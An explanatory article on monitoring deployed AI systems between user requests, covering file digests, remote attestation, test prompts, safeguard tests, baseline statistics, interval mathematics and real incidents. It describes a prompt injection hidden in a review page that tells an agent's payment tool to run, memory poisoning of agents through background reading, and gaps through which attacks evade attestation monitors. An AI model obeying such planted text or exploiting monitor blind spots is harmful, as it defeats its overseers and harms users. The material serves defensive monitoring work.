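# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems between user requests: checks, alerts and the record left for investigators

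## What can change in an AI system between requests

Continuous monitoring of a deployed AI system means checking it at regular intervals, or whenever something in it changes, whether or not anybody is using it. Operators of ordinary software have done this for years. With AI, much of the attention has gone to controls that act during use, such as a filter on the user's question or a rule that blocks a dangerous action. Those controls have nothing to act on when no question or action comes in, but the system can still go wrong then.

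An AI system can change between requests even if its model stays the same. The model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and it does not learn or decide anything while stored on a disk. But it runs as one part of a larger system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI-enabled system as software in which at least one AI component contributes to what the software does. Data pipelines, outside services and infrastructure can all affect the system's behaviour, and people and programs change these at all hours.

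### The loan-scoring service

In this invented example, a lender uses a model to score loan applications. Every night, a scheduled batch job sends the model 30 applications a minute. During the day, loan officers query the same model, and each query passes through a request-time gate, a control that allows or refuses a request or action when it is made.

At 02:12 one night, a deployment (an installation of new software files) loads an outdated model file. The correct file is restored at 02:52. In those 40 minutes the batch, running at 30 applications a minute, scores 1,200 applications wrongly. No officer makes a request during that time, so the gate has no query to allow or refuse, and the service is running the right model again before the officers start work.

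Something similar happened on a larger scale at a real company, the credit bureau Equifax. The US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, *Equifax Inc and Equifax Information Services LLC*) found that Equifax sold inaccurate credit scores after it put "test code" into production on a scoring model server. A press release by the consumer law group NCLC (2025) dates the faulty code to March 2022 and puts the number of consumers with inaccurate scores in the hundreds of thousands. As in the earlier example, the cause was the wrong code on the machine that does the scoring. Neither account attributes the errors to the time of day or to who was asking.

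### The parts around the model

Configuration is the set of values that determine how the system runs, such as which model it loads, how long the model may reason, and what it has permission to do. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a March 26 change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so the tool repeatedly lost the reasoning behind what it was doing, until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic traced all the problems to the product around the model and found no fault in the layer that serves the model. At first, the company could not distinguish the complaints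 from normal variation in user feedback.

The system prompt is a text of instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation, so one edit can change how the system treats every user. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody made an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). At about 11 PM on July 7, an update to code outside the prompt brought discarded instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic messages, before xAI disabled the bot.

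A prompt can also become inaccurate without being edited. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, counts the web addresses, dates, version numbers and model names in them, all of which can go out of date. One Anthropic prompt in the study is 34,900 words long. According to the study, a prompt with more than a dozen such references, not counting duplicates, can become outdated in many places without anyone noticing.

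Many systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for passages to add to the model's input. Its contents depend on its last refresh. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list index refreshes among the causes of drift, the slow departure of a system from its tested behaviour. In another of their examples, an attacker hides text in a product-review page stating that the user has approved a tip and the payment tool should now run. A crawler copies the page into the store, so the hidden text is already there when a user asks for a summary of reviews. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) states more generally that new model versions, prompt templates and document collections can all alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code.

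Even the model can change without the customer noticing if another company hosts it, because the customer only has an address to send requests to and no copy of the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that hosted models may behave differently from one month to the next under the same address and version name. It cites an earlier measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. GPT-4 is old now, but customers still rent models this way.

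Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, have even more parts. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They performed one action at a time, saved an image of the disk after each, and compared the images to see which files had changed. They found nearly everything that defines the agent in ordinary files in one hidden folder: its settings, the credentials (passwords and keys) for messaging accounts and model providers, the texts that set its personality and safety limits, its memory notes, and its list of scheduled jobs. Investigators can recover some older versions of these files from the agent's transcripts, which include the agent's own edits but not those made directly by a person or another program.

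Scheduled jobs matter most between requests because they start background runs, in which the agent works on a schedule or trigger without a user prompt. Such a run can rewrite the agent's memory or send messages while its owner is asleep.

An agent can also put itself into a bad state. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a single OpenClaw-based assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes into a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treated that file as a control file, and any text in it switched the agent into a mode where it answered every message with a bare acknowledgment code. Another component stripped that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours, even though every component was working as designed.

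The safeguards and logs are software too, and they can also stop working. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had run for months without checking anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field, found an empty string, and counted each one as a pass. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, and Gruber and Hilgert found that this cleanup runs early in each startup. Restarting a misbehaving agent, which is most people's first instinct, can therefore destroy older logs that would have explained the misbehaviour.

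### Logs, monitors, alerts and evidence

A log records events, such as an application arriving or a score going out. It may not show that a system has failed, though people often answer "we log everything" when asked whether they monitor one. On the lender's bad night, the batch log might hold 1,200 tidy entries with plausible scores and no errors, because no step in the batch job failed.

A monitor is a process, separate from the AI system, that reads the system's state on a schedule or when something changes. For the lender, one reading might be the identity of the model file in memory. Any such reading between 02:12 and 02:52 would have shown the wrong file, but it would not have stopped the batch. *HANSARD* (2026) uses the phrase "a sensor, not a guard" for the live component of its design for keeping investigable records of AI agents.

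A correct warning that reaches people is not an alert unless it demands somebody's attention. Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, an internal system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight had incorrectly installed new code on its router, the system that routes its stock orders, and the emails referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and it did not act on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but an AI system that emails its warnings to a busy mailing list has the same weakness.

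Evidence, in the strict sense, is a record that an outsider can check without trusting whoever kept it. Owotogbe and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any information that helps to assess a claim about a system, including logs and monitoring outputs. The strict sense is more useful after an incident, such as when a rejected applicant sues a lender that could have edited its own log. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of individual AI decisions, sets about the right standard, which is that a third party can recompute the mathematical links between the records and see "exactly where the evidence stops".

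*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that catching a problem live, reconstructing it afterwards and auditing the system answer different questions, even where they draw on related evidence. People mix them up partly because one stored reading can serve several of these purposes.

### Terms for state and time

An adverse condition is a state in which a system should not be running, such as when it has the wrong model version, a disabled safeguard or a stopped log. The condition is adverse whether or not anyone has been harmed. The lender's system was in an adverse condition from 02:12 to 02:52, and would have been even if no applications had been waiting.

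The monitoring interval is the time between two successive readings of the same thing. The detection delay is the time from the start of an adverse condition to the first reading that shows it. Suppose the lender's monitor had read the model version every 15 minutes, on the quarter hour. The 02:15 reading would have shown the outdated file, in use since 02:12, after a detection delay of 3 minutes and 90 wrong scores. The 02:00 reading would have been good, but it could not have shown whether the right file was still in use at 02:12. As *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) notes, evidence that a condition held at one instant does not establish that it held throughout the next action.

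A related engineering measure, mean time to detection, is the average delay over many incidents. Under the guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), operators should minimise it. The failures Wu reported went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and finding them typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. These figures come from one system with one owner, and they leave out any failures not yet found.

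A forensic gap here means a stretch of time for which no surviving record shows what state the system was in. The term has no standard definition. Wu uses "forensic blind spots" for a slightly different problem, in which the operating system had blocked diagnostic tools and their empty output looked like a clean result. Gruber and Hilgert describe forensic gaps without naming them. OpenClaw does not keep the full text that was in the model's context when it acted, and the agent's memory and settings may have changed again before an investigator arrives.

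The definition includes the word "surviving" because a gap can open weeks later, when somebody deletes old files. Fast detection does not prevent a gap. If the lender's monitor had raised an alarm at 02:15 and stored nothing, staff would have known about the problem within minutes but might still have been unable to show, a month later, which applications the wrong model had scored.

### NIST's definition and categories

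The most systematic public attempt to organize this field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST, the US standards institute, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, which they revised after comparing it with groupings that three language models had proposed. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the reading list grew to 87 papers. The report catalogues what practitioners find difficult but does not test whether any monitoring method works.

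It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", of the system and the components it directly interacts with. This is broad enough to include a yearly test. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and Rao and colleagues leave open how often monitoring should happen.

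They name six categories and attach a question to each. They do not say which categories apply while nobody is using the system, but the definitions are clear enough to infer the answers in the right-hand column below.

| Category | NIST's question | Readable with no user present? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Partly, by running test cases with known answers |
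| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Yes |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | No, it needs people using the system |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Partly: altered files and stolen credentials, but not misuse in conversation |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Partly: whether the approved version and the required logging are in place |
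| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No |

The lender's outdated file falls under at least three of these. It is an operational fault in the deployment, it makes the scores wrong, and if a regulator or an internal committee had approved one particular model, it is also a compliance failure. Operational and compliance monitoring could most directly have caught the fault at 02:15, but Rao and colleagues single out these two categories as taking up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature.

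## What a monitor checks when no request is being served

When no user request is being served, a monitor can inspect the system's files, request signed evidence from the hardware, run its own test cases on the system, or review what the system did recently. The table shows how six checks apply to the lender's service at 02:15, three minutes after the deployment loaded the outdated model file.

| Check | What the monitor compares | Would it have shown the outdated file at 02:15? |
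|---|---|---|
| Digests | The files in use with an approved list | Yes, if the list holds only the current version |
| Remote attestation | Signed measurements with reference values | Yes, if the measurements cover the model file and date from after 02:12 |
| Test prompts | Answers to fixed inputs with stored answers | Yes, if the two models disagree on at least one input |
| Safeguard tests | A safeguard's response with the required one | No |
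| Statistics | Recent inputs and outputs with a baseline | Possibly, but 90 scores are few |
| Review of background runs | An agent's actions with its instructions and permissions | No, since the scoring model is not an agent |

### Digests of files and settings

A digest is a short code of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest. The monitor computes the digest of the file in use, compares it with a list of approved digests, and records whether it matches one. The same check works on a system prompt, a set of filter rules or a configuration file.

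Digests are exact and especially good at detecting unauthorised edits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on an altered system prompt. A monitor that computed a digest of the system prompt as the model received it could have detected each change at its next check, provided whoever made the change could not also edit the approved list.

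This check most easily goes wrong through an error in the approved list. The lender's outdated file was once the right one, so its digest was on the list. If nobody removed it, the 02:15 reading will match. The list has to include only the version that should be running in this service now, rather than every version the lender has ever approved.

The result also depends on which copy of the model the monitor reads. A scoring service may load the model into memory when it starts and not read the file again. If an engineer restored the correct file at 02:52 but forgot to restart the service, the file's digest would match while the service kept scoring applications with the outdated model.

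Digests are slow to compute for large language models, whose files can exceed 100 GB. At a gigabyte a second, a 100 GB file takes 100 seconds. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE, proposes encrypting the model file with a method that adds an integrity tag. The machine has to decrypt the file anyway, and decryption fails if anyone has altered it. This alone would not have helped the lender, because an old file encrypted in the same way also decrypts without error. The draft also recommends recording the resulting digest, which the monitor can compare with the list.

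A matching digest does not show that the approved version works well. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The digests would have matched throughout, because the instruction was part of the approved prompt.

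Some files have no single correct digest. An agent's memory notes, for example, are supposed to change, so a new digest shows only that they changed. Customers of a hosted model can't compute a digest for it because they don't have the model file.

### Remote attestation

A digest is only as reliable as the machine that reports it. An attacker who controls the operating system can have it report the approved digest whatever is really running. Remote attestation gets around this by having the hardware sign the report, in an exchange of four steps:

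1. Challenge: a verifier on another machine sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. Measurement: the machine collects digests of the software it has loaded, starting with the firmware.
3. Signature: a protected part of the processor signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip and that software cannot extract.
4. Verification: the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with reference values.

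*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference design from the internet standards body IETF, calls the machine the Attester, its signed report the Evidence, and whoever acts on the verifier's result the Relying Party. In one example, a bank system refuses to transact with any system not known to be in a good state.

The nonce keeps old evidence from passing as new. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) places it inside the signed claims, so the verifier can tell that the machine produced the evidence for this check. Without it, a machine compromised at 02:12 could keep sending the good report it signed at 02:00.

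Most operators attest a machine once, when it starts, and assume nothing changes afterwards. The MITRE draft (version 0.9.6, dated May 2026) is an attempt to make attestation continuous. It applies to software inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor shields even from the company running the machine. Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers.

The platform layer covers the hardware and its firmware. The verifier checks that the protected environment is genuine, that the firmware is no older than a set minimum, and that debugging access is off. If the operator requires attestation of the graphics processors that run the model, each one must supply a report, and the whole machine fails the check if any processor does.

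The image layer covers the software loaded on the machine, such as containers (packaged programs) and their signatures. It also covers most of the AI-specific items: the model weights, system prompts, filter rules, and a signed list of the document sources that a retrieval system may use. A customer's reference values cannot override the platform vendor's values for the operating system and monitoring software. This restriction is a defence against insiders.

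The runtime layer covers what happens after startup, and by default the machine gathers evidence for it every 60 seconds. It compares tables in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with their values at startup, and checks newly started programs and outgoing network connections against lists of permitted ones. The platform and image layers can only pass or fail, but the runtime layer can also produce an intermediate "alert" when a program behaves oddly.

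During the lender's incident, the platform layer would have passed because the machine was genuine. The runtime layer would probably have passed too, since an older model starts the same programs and opens the same connections. That leaves the image layer, for which the draft has machines gather evidence at startup and when containers start or stop, with no fixed schedule in between. The mismatch would show if the 02:12 deployment restarted the container. But if it swapped the file inside a running container, the minute-by-minute checks could keep passing until somebody requested a full attestation, which the draft recommends supporting.

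In this design the comparison runs inside or right beside the protected environment, and only a signed verdict leaves it. This keeps the raw evidence private and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory, but the recipient has to trust the comparing software and its settings, so the draft recommends measuring those settings as well.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can attach code to kernel functions without altering the tables being checked, and that Python code a program fetches while running may escape measurement. They also acknowledge that attacks that only change data, such as switching on an administrator flag, leave no trace in this evidence. The draft is a specification, so it includes no measurements of how often the layers catch real faults.

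### Test prompts with known answers

Digests and attestation establish which parts are in place, and a test prompt shows what those parts do together. The lender's monitor could submit 20 invented applications and compare the scores with those the approved model gave them earlier. If the approved model always gives the same score to the same application, the monitor will detect the outdated model if it scores even one of the 20 differently. The lender can improve the chances of this by choosing applications that past versions scored differently from one another. It also has to label the applications as tests so that nobody offers a loan to an invented applicant.

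Language models are harder to test this way because the same prompt can produce different answers. Software usually picks each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the numbers the model computes vary slightly with the chip and with the other requests the server is handling.

Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging. Their test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token (a word or part of a word), along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each candidate token. The test compares each candidate's average log probability in an older batch of replies with its average in a newer batch, then averages the sizes of these differences across candidates. To check whether the result could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two batches and counts how often a random split produces an average difference at least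 as large.

In trials on small open models, this test could detect a single step of additional training. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. The researchers then tested 189 live endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, but had no independent record to check them against. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details.

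*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects changes to a model from its replies alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway returned log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which the model has two first tokens almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model chooses its top-rated token, so an ordinary prompt keeps giving the same first token after a small change to the model. A tied prompt gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change can break the tie, so that one of them stops appearing. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from an ordinary prompt shrinks to nothing relative to the noise, while the signal from a tied prompt grows without limit for almost any change to the model.

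To find such prompts, the monitor sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. It samples the chosen prompts 50 times for reference and three times at each later check. Three samples of one prompt would be too few, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens gives the same one all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The method therefore combines five prompts. Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which the provider Together AI had redirected an old model's address to an entirely different model.

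Neither test shows what changed or whether the answers got worse. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and keep answering them the old way. The tests work best as cheap first checks, followed by a fuller examination when they detect a change.

Tests of answer quality can miss a fault that affects only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is the most detailed public example. It describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September of that year.

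| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | August 5 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | September 4, reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16 |
| A bad setting put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in replies to English questions | August 25 | No share given; Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
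| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem has both dates) | No share given; Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups first. These tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic judged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

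The routing fault was hard to detect with test prompts when it affected few requests. If each prompt had a 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, a monitor sending 100 prompts would have had about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of hitting the fault at least once, and one poor answer in a hundred would hardly change a benchmark score. At the 16% peak, 20 prompts would have had a 97% chance of hitting it. These figures assume that each prompt is routed independently. But a user's follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so 100 prompts in one conversation would have been little more likely to reach a wrong server than a single prompt. Prompts sent directly to a healthy server would have missed the fault altogether. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

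The test also has to reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A monitor that opens a fresh session for each test would have missed it. For an assistant that people leave and return to, at least one scheduled test should run in a session that has been left idle.

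### Tests that safeguards still respond

A safeguard can fail even when its files are correct. The program that applies the rules may have crashed, or a new route may bypass it. Spina and colleagues propose that the machine take a digest of the guardrail files as it loads them. This would detect a changed rule, but it would not show whether any program is still applying the rules an hour later.

A monitor can test a safeguard directly by sending a request that the safeguard must block. The lender's monitor could query the scoring service from a test account that lacks permission and check that the query is refused. It should also send a permitted query and check that it returns a score, because a safeguard that refuses every query would pass the first test. Published accounts of operators running scheduled tests like these on live AI safeguards are hard to find.

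The monitor must require the specific response, unlike Wu's 67 dead checks, which treated an empty string as a pass. If the safeguard is supposed to block a payment or a deletion, the test needs to target a dummy account or a worthless file, because the action will go through when the safeguard fails.

A pass covers only the inputs the monitor tried. A filter that stops the usual test phrase may let a reworded attack through. On the night of the lender's incident, the gate was working and would have passed all these tests, but the batch kept using the wrong model.

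### Comparing recent inputs and outputs with a baseline

This check needs no special inputs because it uses the system's recent traffic. The monitor computes a few summary figures and compares them with the same figures from a period when the system was known to be working. For the lender, these might be the average income on the applications, the share with missing fields, the average score and the share above the approval line. Watching inputs and outputs separately helps to locate a fault. If the scores shift but the applications have not changed, the cause is more likely to be the system than a change in the applicants.

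By 02:15 the outdated model had produced 90 scores. Suppose the approved model passes 60% of applicants and the outdated one 50%. Among 90 applications, a gap of that size could still plausibly be due to chance. By 02:45 there would be 990 wrong scores, too many for chance to be a reasonable explanation. But if both models pass 60% of applicants and choose different people, the approval rate will stay the same no matter how many scores accumulate. The check also depends on traffic, which the lender has at night only because the batch is running.

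A baseline also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues note that changes in production data can make earlier test results less representative of the current system, and a baseline built from last year's applicants can become less representative in the same way. Spina and colleagues leave this kind of monitoring to outside tools, and their draft does not yet define a format for the results.

An operator can also count complaints. In August 2025 they were the main sign of three faults affecting Claude, but the early ones were hard to tell from normal variation. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine load-balancing change began sending more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

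Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Summary figures could help somewhat, since a program can count Thai characters in replies to English questions without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A count can show that something is wrong, but an engineer would still need to see examples of the subtler faults.

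### Reviewing what agents did in background runs

After an agent has worked unprompted, the monitor can review what it did. It checks the record of the run, including the tools the agent used, the files it changed and the messages it sent, against the agent's instructions and permissions. It then lists runs for a person to look at. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes such a system at OpenAI. After a coding agent's session ends, a model based on GPT-5.4 Thinking examines the agent's tool use and reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

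A review like this looks for bad actions, but *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every action looks ordinary. OpenClaw and related assistants have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to check things like email, news feeds and message channels. These checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background stays in its context when the user returns.

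By default, the chat window shows the user only explicit alerts and hides the heartbeat's prompt, the agent's tool calls and their results. If the agent decides that nothing needs attention, it replies with a fixed code, and the software recognises the code and suppresses the message.

The researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had five OpenClaw agents browse it during heartbeats. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. The researchers planted nine misleading posts, which recommended software versions with known security holes, favoured risky financial products, or cited academic papers that do not exist. None of the posts contained hidden commands.

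The researchers first questioned the agents in the same session. When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent with the "bold" personality followed the false information in 61% of runs, and the "skeptical" one in 17%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the poster's rank, which is bad news because anyone with several accounts can fake agreement.

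Next the researchers tested whether the false information would last. Before the session ended, a simulated user asked the agent to save its notes, and the researchers then gave the agent a related task in a new session. When the user explicitly asked it to review the day and save useful findings, the agent saved the false information to long-term memory in 91% of runs and was misled by it later in 76%. Web search during the later task reduced the 76% to 42%. When the user casually said "oh and jot down anything interesting from today", the agent saved the false information in 27% of runs and was misled in 18%. With no request to save, both figures were zero.

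The effect was much weaker under more natural conditions. When the misleading post was one of 20 in a growing feed, even the explicit request led to saving in only 29% of runs and to a misled agent in 18%. With five agents and nine posts, each of these rates appears to rest on only 45 runs. Another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The results show that the route exists, but they are not strong enough to estimate how often it matters in ordinary use.

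In these experiments, the heartbeat put the false information into the session, and the user's own request later moved it into permanent memory. Each event would look legitimate if reviewed alone, because the agent had permission to read the feed and was obeying its owner when it saved the information. To catch the problem, a review has to trace each new line of memory back to its source, across both events. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling memory entries with their sources and running heartbeats in a separate context, though they did not test either remedy.

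They used the OpenClaw version of January 24, 2026. A fix proposed on February 16 removes heartbeat turns from the session transcript when the agent had nothing to report. This leaves less stray material in the agent's context, but the session is still shared. The fix also removes turns that a reviewer would read, including those in which the agent absorbed something without reporting it. An operator who adopts the fix should keep a separate copy of the removed turns where the agent can't access it.

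## How the monitoring interval limits what can be known after an incident

What investigators can find out depends heavily on a monitoring interval that somebody chose long before the incident. If the lender's monitor reads the model version once an hour, its readings at 02:00 and 03:00 both show the right file, and it misses the outdated file that was in use from 02:12 to 02:52. The night's records show no fault, so a month later nobody has a reason to doubt any of the 1,200 wrong scores. With a reading every five minutes, eight readings would have shown the outdated file.

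### Readings every T minutes

Suppose the monitor takes an instant, correct reading every T minutes, and faults start at random times relative to this schedule.

If a fault lasts until somebody repairs it, the next reading will show it. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval between readings, so the detection delay ranges from zero to the full interval, T, and averages T/2. With hourly readings, the delay is 30 minutes on average and an hour at worst.

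A fault shorter than the monitoring interval T can start and end between two readings. If it lasts d minutes, a reading shows it only if it starts in the last d minutes before that reading. Those minutes make up d/T of the interval, so the monitor catches the fault with probability d/T. An hourly monitor has a 2/3 chance of catching a 40-minute fault, and misses it only if the fault starts within 20 minutes after a reading. The lender was unlucky that its fault started 12 minutes after one. If the deployment had run at 02:21, the 03:00 reading would have shown the wrong file.

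Even when the monitor catches a fault, investigators know only that it began after the last good reading before it and ended before the first good reading after it. Each of those readings is at most T away from the true start or end, so the span between them is at most d + 2T, and d + T on average. The lender has to review every application scored in that span, since the wrong model may have handled any of them.

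| Interval | Readings that show the fault | Detection delay | Surrounding good readings | Applications to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | Never detected | 02:00 and 03:00 | None, as nothing prompts a review |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 18 minutes | 02:00 and 03:00 | 1,800 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 3 minutes | 02:00 and 03:00 | 1,800 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 8 minutes | 02:10 and 03:00 | 1,500 |
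| 5 minutes | 8 | 3 minutes | 02:10 and 02:55 | 1,350 |

On this night, the 15-minute monitor would have detected the fault sooner than the 10-minute one because one of its readings happened to fall just after the deployment. The average delays of 7.5 and 5 minutes apply across many faults and don't predict the delay for any single fault.

With five-minute readings, the lender reviews 1,350 applications to find the 1,200 affected. The batch scored 1,050 of the 1,350 between the first bad reading at 02:15 and the last at 02:50. It scored the other 300 in the five-minute intervals just before and just after that period. The file changed at an unknown moment in each interval, and half of the 300 turn out to be fine. Counting all 1,050 as affected assumes that nobody put the right file back for a minute or two between bad readings.

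The assumption of random timing can also fail. If the lender's deployments always run at 02:12 and its hourly readings always fall on the hour, the next reading will always come 48 minutes after a bad deployment, rather than the average of 30. The lender can easily fix this by scheduling an extra reading straight after each deployment.

### Readings that can miss a fault

Some checks, such as test prompts, can miss a fault that is present. Suppose the monitor takes readings at intervals of T, and each reading detects the fault with probability s, independently of the others. Detection then takes 1/s readings on average. The first reading comes T/2 after the fault starts, on average, and each further reading adds T, so the mean delay is T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2). If half the readings miss the fault, the mean delay is 1.5T, three times the T/2 delay with perfect readings.

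The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A monitor that sent one prompt an hour would have had s = 0.008 and a mean delay of 7,470 minutes, or just over five days. Sending 100 prompts an hour would have raised s to about 0.55 and cut the mean delay to about 79 minutes. These estimates assume that the fault stayed at 0.8%, that each prompt was routed independently, and that the monitor could recognise a single bad answer.

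If each reading has a chance s of detecting a lasting fault, the chance of detecting it within k independent readings is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain results from a monitor that watched simulated robots for rule violations. The monitor's chance of detecting a violation in one reading averaged 60% across four environments, and it detected 61.3% of violations overall. The paper attributes the small difference to violations that lasted long enough for another reading. But one more independent reading of every missed violation would have raised the total to about 79%, so few violations can have received a useful second reading.

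The formula's weak point is its assumption that readings are independent. Taking more readings can help if the monitor misses a fault by chance, but not if it cannot detect that fault at all. For example, if the lender never removed the outdated file's digest from its approved list, every reading will pass, whether the monitor takes one an hour or one a second.

Suppose a monitor always detects half of all kinds of fault and never detects the rest. Averaged over faults, s is 1/2, so ten readings should find 99.9% of lasting faults according to the formula. But the first reading finds half of them, and the next nine find nothing more.

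Many monitors seem unable to detect some kinds of incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have noticed a problem before a monitor would have reported it, but the share is large enough that many of the incidents were probably of kinds the monitors could not detect. A shorter interval does not help with those, but adding a different kind of check might, such as using test applications alongside digests. The lender can also deliberately load an outdated file into a test copy of the service to see whether the monitor reports it.

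### The interval that costs least

Frequent readings cost money and infrequent ones let harm accumulate, so there is an interval at which the total is lowest. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the number of faults per hour, and h the harm per hour while a fault goes undetected. With T now in hours, checking costs c/T per hour. Each fault goes undetected for T/2 on average, so the expected harm per hour is λhT/2. The total is

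c/T + λhT/2

Setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives c/T² = λh/2, and therefore

T* = √(2c/(λh))

For the lender, suppose a check costs $0.02, faults occur once per 720 hours (30 days), and an undetected fault does $500 of harm an hour. Then T* is √0.0576 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes. Over 720 hours, the lender would spend $60 on checks and expect $60 of harm, for a total of $120. Checking every five minutes would raise the total to about $194, most of it for checks, and checking hourly would raise it to about $264, nearly all of it harm.

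Nobody knows λ or h precisely, but the total cost changes little near the optimal interval. If the estimated fault rate is four times too high, the calculated interval is half as long as it should be, and the total cost rises by only 25%.

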